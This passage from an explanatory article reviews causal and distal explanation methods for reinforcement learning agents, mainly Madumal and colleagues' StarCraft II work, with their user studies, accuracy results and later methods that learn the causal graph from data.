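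Madumal and colleagues suggested that building trust may take more interaction, or that their agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". The first suggestion fits advice from Hoffman and colleagues, who designed their trust scale for people with considerable experience of a system, not for use straight after an explanation. The participants watched short clips in a session of about 40 minutes and never played with or against the agent.

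The second suggestion raises a problem with the hypothesis, because if an agent plays badly, people who understand it better should trust it less. A better test would measure whether explanations help people trust a good agent and distrust a bad one, which would require at least two agents of different quality.

### Limits of the method

The main weakness the team acknowledged is that someone must draw the graph by hand. A missing or reversed arrow would lead to wrong explanations, and each new domain needs a new graph. Later researchers have tried to remove this requirement. For example, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) presents a method that learns the graph from data.

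The StarCraft II model was also small, with nine variables, and the team assumed that the relationships between them were linear. This is a strong assumption even in the simplified game, because an extra supply depot helps most when an army is close to its size limit and does little otherwise, while a linear equation gives every depot the same effect. The team suggested using other kinds of regression where linear equations don't fit, and planned to extend the model to continuous actions.

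## How was the method revised, and what have other researchers made of it?

The equations in an action influence model predict how an action will change the game. They can show that building a supply depot was a good idea, but not that the agent built it for that reason. An agent that had learned to build depots at every opportunity would still get a sensible explanation about the size of its army. Madumal, Sonenberg and colleagues raised this objection to their own earlier method in *Distal Explanations for Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), and replaced the equations with a model of the agent's policy. They also added what the agent will do later, which people often mention when they explain an agent's behaviour.

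### How people explain an agent

The addition came from a study of 30 people who watched RL agents play StarCraft II. Some only saw the game, some also received explanations from the 2009 template method of Khan and colleagues, and some received causal explanations from an action influence model. Each participant then watched new behaviour and explained it in their own words eight times, and the team coded the 240 explanations by hand.

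The two most common of the nine codes were for the agent's actions and for features of the game, followed by the agent's future actions. One participant wrote that the AI wanted barracks "so that it can then train soldiers to engage in attacks". Participants in all three groups mentioned causes, including the group that received no explanations, so they weren't simply copying what they had been shown.

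Madumal and colleagues interpreted these answers as opportunity chains, an idea from the psychologists Denis Hilton and John McClure. In an opportunity chain, A enables B and B causes C. In the team's example, water from a storm enables ice to form the next day, and the ice causes an accident. In StarCraft II, barracks make it possible to train marines, soldiers who can destroy enemy targets. The team calls the later action the distal action.

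The coding supports a looser conclusion than this, because the code covers any reference to a future action, whether or not the explanation says that the present action makes it possible. StarCraft II also lends itself to such explanations, since players build one thing in order to get another. People explaining how an agent balances a pole might have less reason to mention future actions.

### The distal explanation model

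The revised method starts with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the state. A test might check whether the agent has more than a certain number of units, and each path through the tests ends in an action. During training, the program stores each state with the action the agent took, then fits the tree to these pairs. The tree is a surrogate policy, a simpler, readable model trained to imitate the agent's policy. A large tree would fill an explanation with conditions, so the team allowed only as many endpoints as there are actions, which means a tree for four actions has three tests.

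The program then uses the causal graph, which a person still has to draw, to filter what the explanation mentions. Suppose the path to "train marine" tests the numbers of barracks and units, and the causal chain for that action runs from units to destroyed units and buildings. Only the number of units appears in both, so the explanation mentions units but not barracks. As before, the program adds the rewards as the agent's goal.

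This filter partly undoes the revision. The team added the tree to show what the agent's choice depended on, but the filter can remove a test that influenced that choice if the test's variable isn't on the right chain in the graph a person made.

To answer a "why not?" question, the program looks for a small change that would have altered the decision. It takes each test on the path, starting with the last, moves the tested value just across the threshold and runs the tree again. It then compares the actual and altered values, keeping only variables on the causal chain of the action the person asked about. The thresholds provide the comparison values that the older method left undefined.

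The explanations' term for the comparison value, "optimal number", is misleading because a threshold only marks where the tree switches from one action to another. Crossing it may also lead to an action other than the one in the question, and the procedure has no step for that case.

A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, predicts the distal action and the expected reward from the agent's previous states and actions. The program includes the distal action in the explanation only if it is on the causal chain of the current action. The team settled for a prediction because a model-free agent does not have the rules of the game, which would let a program look up which actions each action makes possible. The network learns which action tends to follow the current one, but it does not learn whether that action could have happened anyway.

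A player might ask why the agent trained a marine instead of building barracks. The older method produces the explanation that training a marine is more desirable because it gives the agent more units, and the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The distal explanation adds that the agent has fewer units than the optimal number and trains the marine "to enable the action attack".

### Predicting the agent

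Madumal's team repeated the task prediction test on the six domains they had used before.

| Domain | Older equations (best version) | Small tree | Tree of unlimited size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.83% | 97.10% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.66% | 86.75% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.44% | 86.19% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.82% | 72.91% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 67.99% | 69.28% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.36% | 86.04% |

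The small tree beat the older equations in every environment tested, by margins from 0.7 percentage points in LunarLander to 19 in MountainCar. Some improvement was likely, because the tree learns directly from the agent's actions, while the equations predict only the state.

In StarCraft II, three yes-or-no tests reproduce nearly everything the agent does, which makes it an easy agent to explain. In BipedalWalker, the tree gets about a third of the agent's actions wrong. In those cases, an explanation based on the tree would give reasons for a choice the agent didn't make. Letting the tree grow without limit rarely helped much, and in StarCraft II it lowered accuracy by 11 points, perhaps because the larger tree fitted noise in its training data.

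### The study of 90 people

The team then tested the explanations on 90 people, recruited through Mechanical Turk, in three scenarios built with StarCraft II. In the adversarial scenario, the agent builds a base and attacks the enemy's, as in the earlier study of 120 people. In the rescue scenario, it finds a missing unit and flies it home. In the collaborative scenario, the agent and the participant each control one side of a divided map. Together they must build the series of structures needed to create an elite unit, which the participant takes to a base.

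Each participant went through all three scenarios, with no explanations in one, causal explanations in another and distal explanations in the third. Each combination of scenario and explanation type had 30 participants. In every scenario they watched four clips, asked "why?" and "why not?" questions if explanations were available, and then answered four test questions. They predicted the agent's next action in the adversarial and rescue scenarios, and chose their own next action in the collaborative one.

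| Scenario | Distal | Causal | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 60% | 53% | 38% |
| Rescue | 80% | 71% | 62% |
| Collaborative | 81% | 50% | 46% |

These scores are percentages of correct answers. The paper gives the causal score in the adversarial scenario as 53% in one comparison and 50% in another, but the statistics for both comparisons fit 53%.

Distal explanations did significantly better than no explanations in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative one (p < 0.001). The differences from causal explanations in the adversarial (p = 0.297) and rescue (p = 0.095) scenarios could be due to chance. The abstract's claim of "improved outcomes over the three scenarios" compared with both alternatives is therefore too broad. The conclusion limits that claim to the collaborative scenario.

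Madumal and colleagues left the reason for the large result in the collaborative task to further research. Each building in the task makes another possible, as in a long opportunity chain, so explanations of what enables what may have been especially useful there. The test may also have favoured distal explanations, because participants had to give a next action and these explanations include a coming action. Distal explanations differ from causal ones in giving a threshold and a later action, and the study can't separate the effects of these two differences.

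The older method did less well this time. Causal explanations significantly outperformed no explanations only in the adversarial scenario, and only on one of two statistical tests. A z-test on the proportions of correct answers gave p = 0.019, but it treats all 120 answers in a group as independent. Each person gave four of those answers, and one person's answers are likely to be related. A t-test that appears to compare people's total scores gave p = 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

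In the study of 120 people, Madumal and colleagues found that causal explanations raised the share of correct predictions by about 16 percentage points. The second study does not overturn that result, since the rise in its adversarial scenario was 15 points. Its estimate is less certain, though, because each person made half as many predictions. The evidence that the benefit extends to other tasks is much weaker. The gain was 9 points in the rescue scenario and 4 in the collaborative one, and neither was significant on either test.

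Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. In the collaborative scenario, distal explanations received a 5 for completeness, sufficient detail, satisfaction and understanding about 40% of the time, roughly twice as often as causal explanations. The only other significant difference was for sufficient detail in the adversarial scenario (56% against 40%).

At the end of the paper, the researchers again named the hand-drawn causal graph as a weakness. They had drawn one for each scenario and for each of the five other domains, and acknowledged that this might not be feasible in larger domains. They also warned that participants may have relied on common sense about fights and rescues, and that the results might not extend to different tasks such as path planning or manufacturing. Next, they wanted agents to discover the graph during training. The researchers could also steer the agent's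 exploration towards experiences that produce a better graph for explanation.

Madumal and colleagues released the paper as a preprint. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it as one, and searches found no journal version.

### Replacing the hand-drawn graph

Researchers still treat action influence models as a starting point. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (November 2026) lists them first among causal methods for explaining agents. Researchers who build on them often try to remove the need for a person to draw the causal graph.

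In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers and identifies the hand-crafted causal model as the shortcoming of Madumal's work. The Melbourne team's studies with people were unusual, since only 55 of the 238 surveyed papers directly within the field included a user study.

Saulières's survey lists only one method that explains an action by the later actions it allows, a 2011 system by Dodson and colleagues that advised students on courses. The system could explain that it recommended a course because that course would let the student take others later. Madumal's distal explanations do much the same for a game-playing agent, although the survey groups them with causal models.

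The most direct successor is a method by Milani, Moll and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Network Approach to Explainable Reinforcement Learning with Distal Information*. They took Madumal's distal method as their starting point and learned the graph from the agent's stored experience, using an algorithm called NOTEARS. Given a table X with n observations of d variables, the algorithm looks for a matrix W whose entries are the strengths of the arrows between variables. It minimizes

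(1/2n)‖X − XW‖² + λ‖W‖₁, subject to tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0.

The first term measures how much the variables' values differ from what the arrows predict. The second penalizes arrows to keep the graph simple, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The condition after "subject to" rules out loops. W∘W squares every entry of W, and the expression equals zero only when no path of arrows leads back to its start. The algorithm then deletes the weakest arrows.

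Milani and colleagues needed human judgment as well as data to determine the graph. They assumed, for example, that the action depends on every current variable and influences every later one. They also tried several other algorithms, one of which produced a graph in which the reward influenced the action. They recognized this as an error because they already knew that actions lead to rewards.

Their explanations also include the total reward the agent can expect. In their example from the Taxi domain, where the agent must fetch a passenger, the agent prefers going west to going south. Both lead to picking up the passenger, so the distal action can't explain the preference, but the predicted returns of 3.75 for west and 0.73 for south can. The team tested prediction accuracy in three of the domains Madumal had used, which allowed comparison with his results. They also asked people to rate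 the explanations alongside those from baseline methods. These ratings measure which explanations people prefer, but someone can prefer an explanation and still predict the agent badly.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Zhongwei Yu and colleagues obtain the graph through statistical tests. They take the current state and action as inputs and the next state and other outcomes as outputs. For each input u and output v, they test whether u still helps predict v once all the other inputs are known. If it does, they draw an arrow from u to v, since inputs come before outputs. A neural network then estimates how much each arrow matters for a given action, which turns the general graph into an action influence model. Unlike Madumal's method, this also works for continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine.

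Yu's team tested the method on a StarCraft II task in which the agent had to produce as many marines as possible. It recovered several rules of the game, including that barracks require a supply depot and that marines come from barracks. But it found no arrow from workers to money, although workers collect the minerals that pay for everything. The researchers attributed this to the agent not having tried building more workers often enough for the link to appear in the data. A graph learned this way can therefore miss a link that any experienced player would include. People still had to choose the six variables, because the game's original interface provides hundreds.

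The same causal model can also help train the agent, so that the agent learns from the model used to explain its actions. This partly addresses Madumal's objection to his own equations. To explain an action, the program also simulates what the agent would do next using the agent's policy instead of a separate network's prediction. Yu's team did not compare their method directly with Madumal's. Their main experiments measured how accurately the method recovered causal links and how well agents learned with it, but did not test the explanations on people.

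Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, object to labelling each arrow with an action, which is a more basic part of the design. In a strategy game with many units, attacking units can do little except attack, so an arrow from them to the enemy's base is always present. A viewer learns little from it beyond what they could see by watching the game. Their graphs instead link strategic quantities chosen by experts, such as the number of barracks or of each type of soldier.

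To decide whether one quantity influences another, the researchers fit a model of many small regression trees that predicts how the second will change. They then vary the first, hold the others fixed and draw an arrow if about 97.5% or more of the estimated effects have the same sign. For a small strategy game with 14 variables, this took half a second, compared with 7.4 and 20.9 seconds for two methods based on independence tests. They describe the result as a surrogate for the agent's behaviour, not a record of its internal reasoning.

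Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller left action influence models out of their comparisons, arguing that those models explain the effects of single actions while their own method explains strategy. They tested their explanations on only eight experienced strategy game players, who each predicted what would happen next under two conditions. All eight answered correctly with the causal graphs, compared with four when they had scores for the importance of each feature and access to earlier moments in the game. The researchers call this evidence exploratory.

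The players also rated the graphs on measures taken from Madumal's work, including satisfaction and sufficient detail, and most average ratings were above 4 out of 5. But one expert was confused by two arrows showing that each of two unit types reduced the other, and understood that the agent was trading one type off against the other only after the experimenter clarified.
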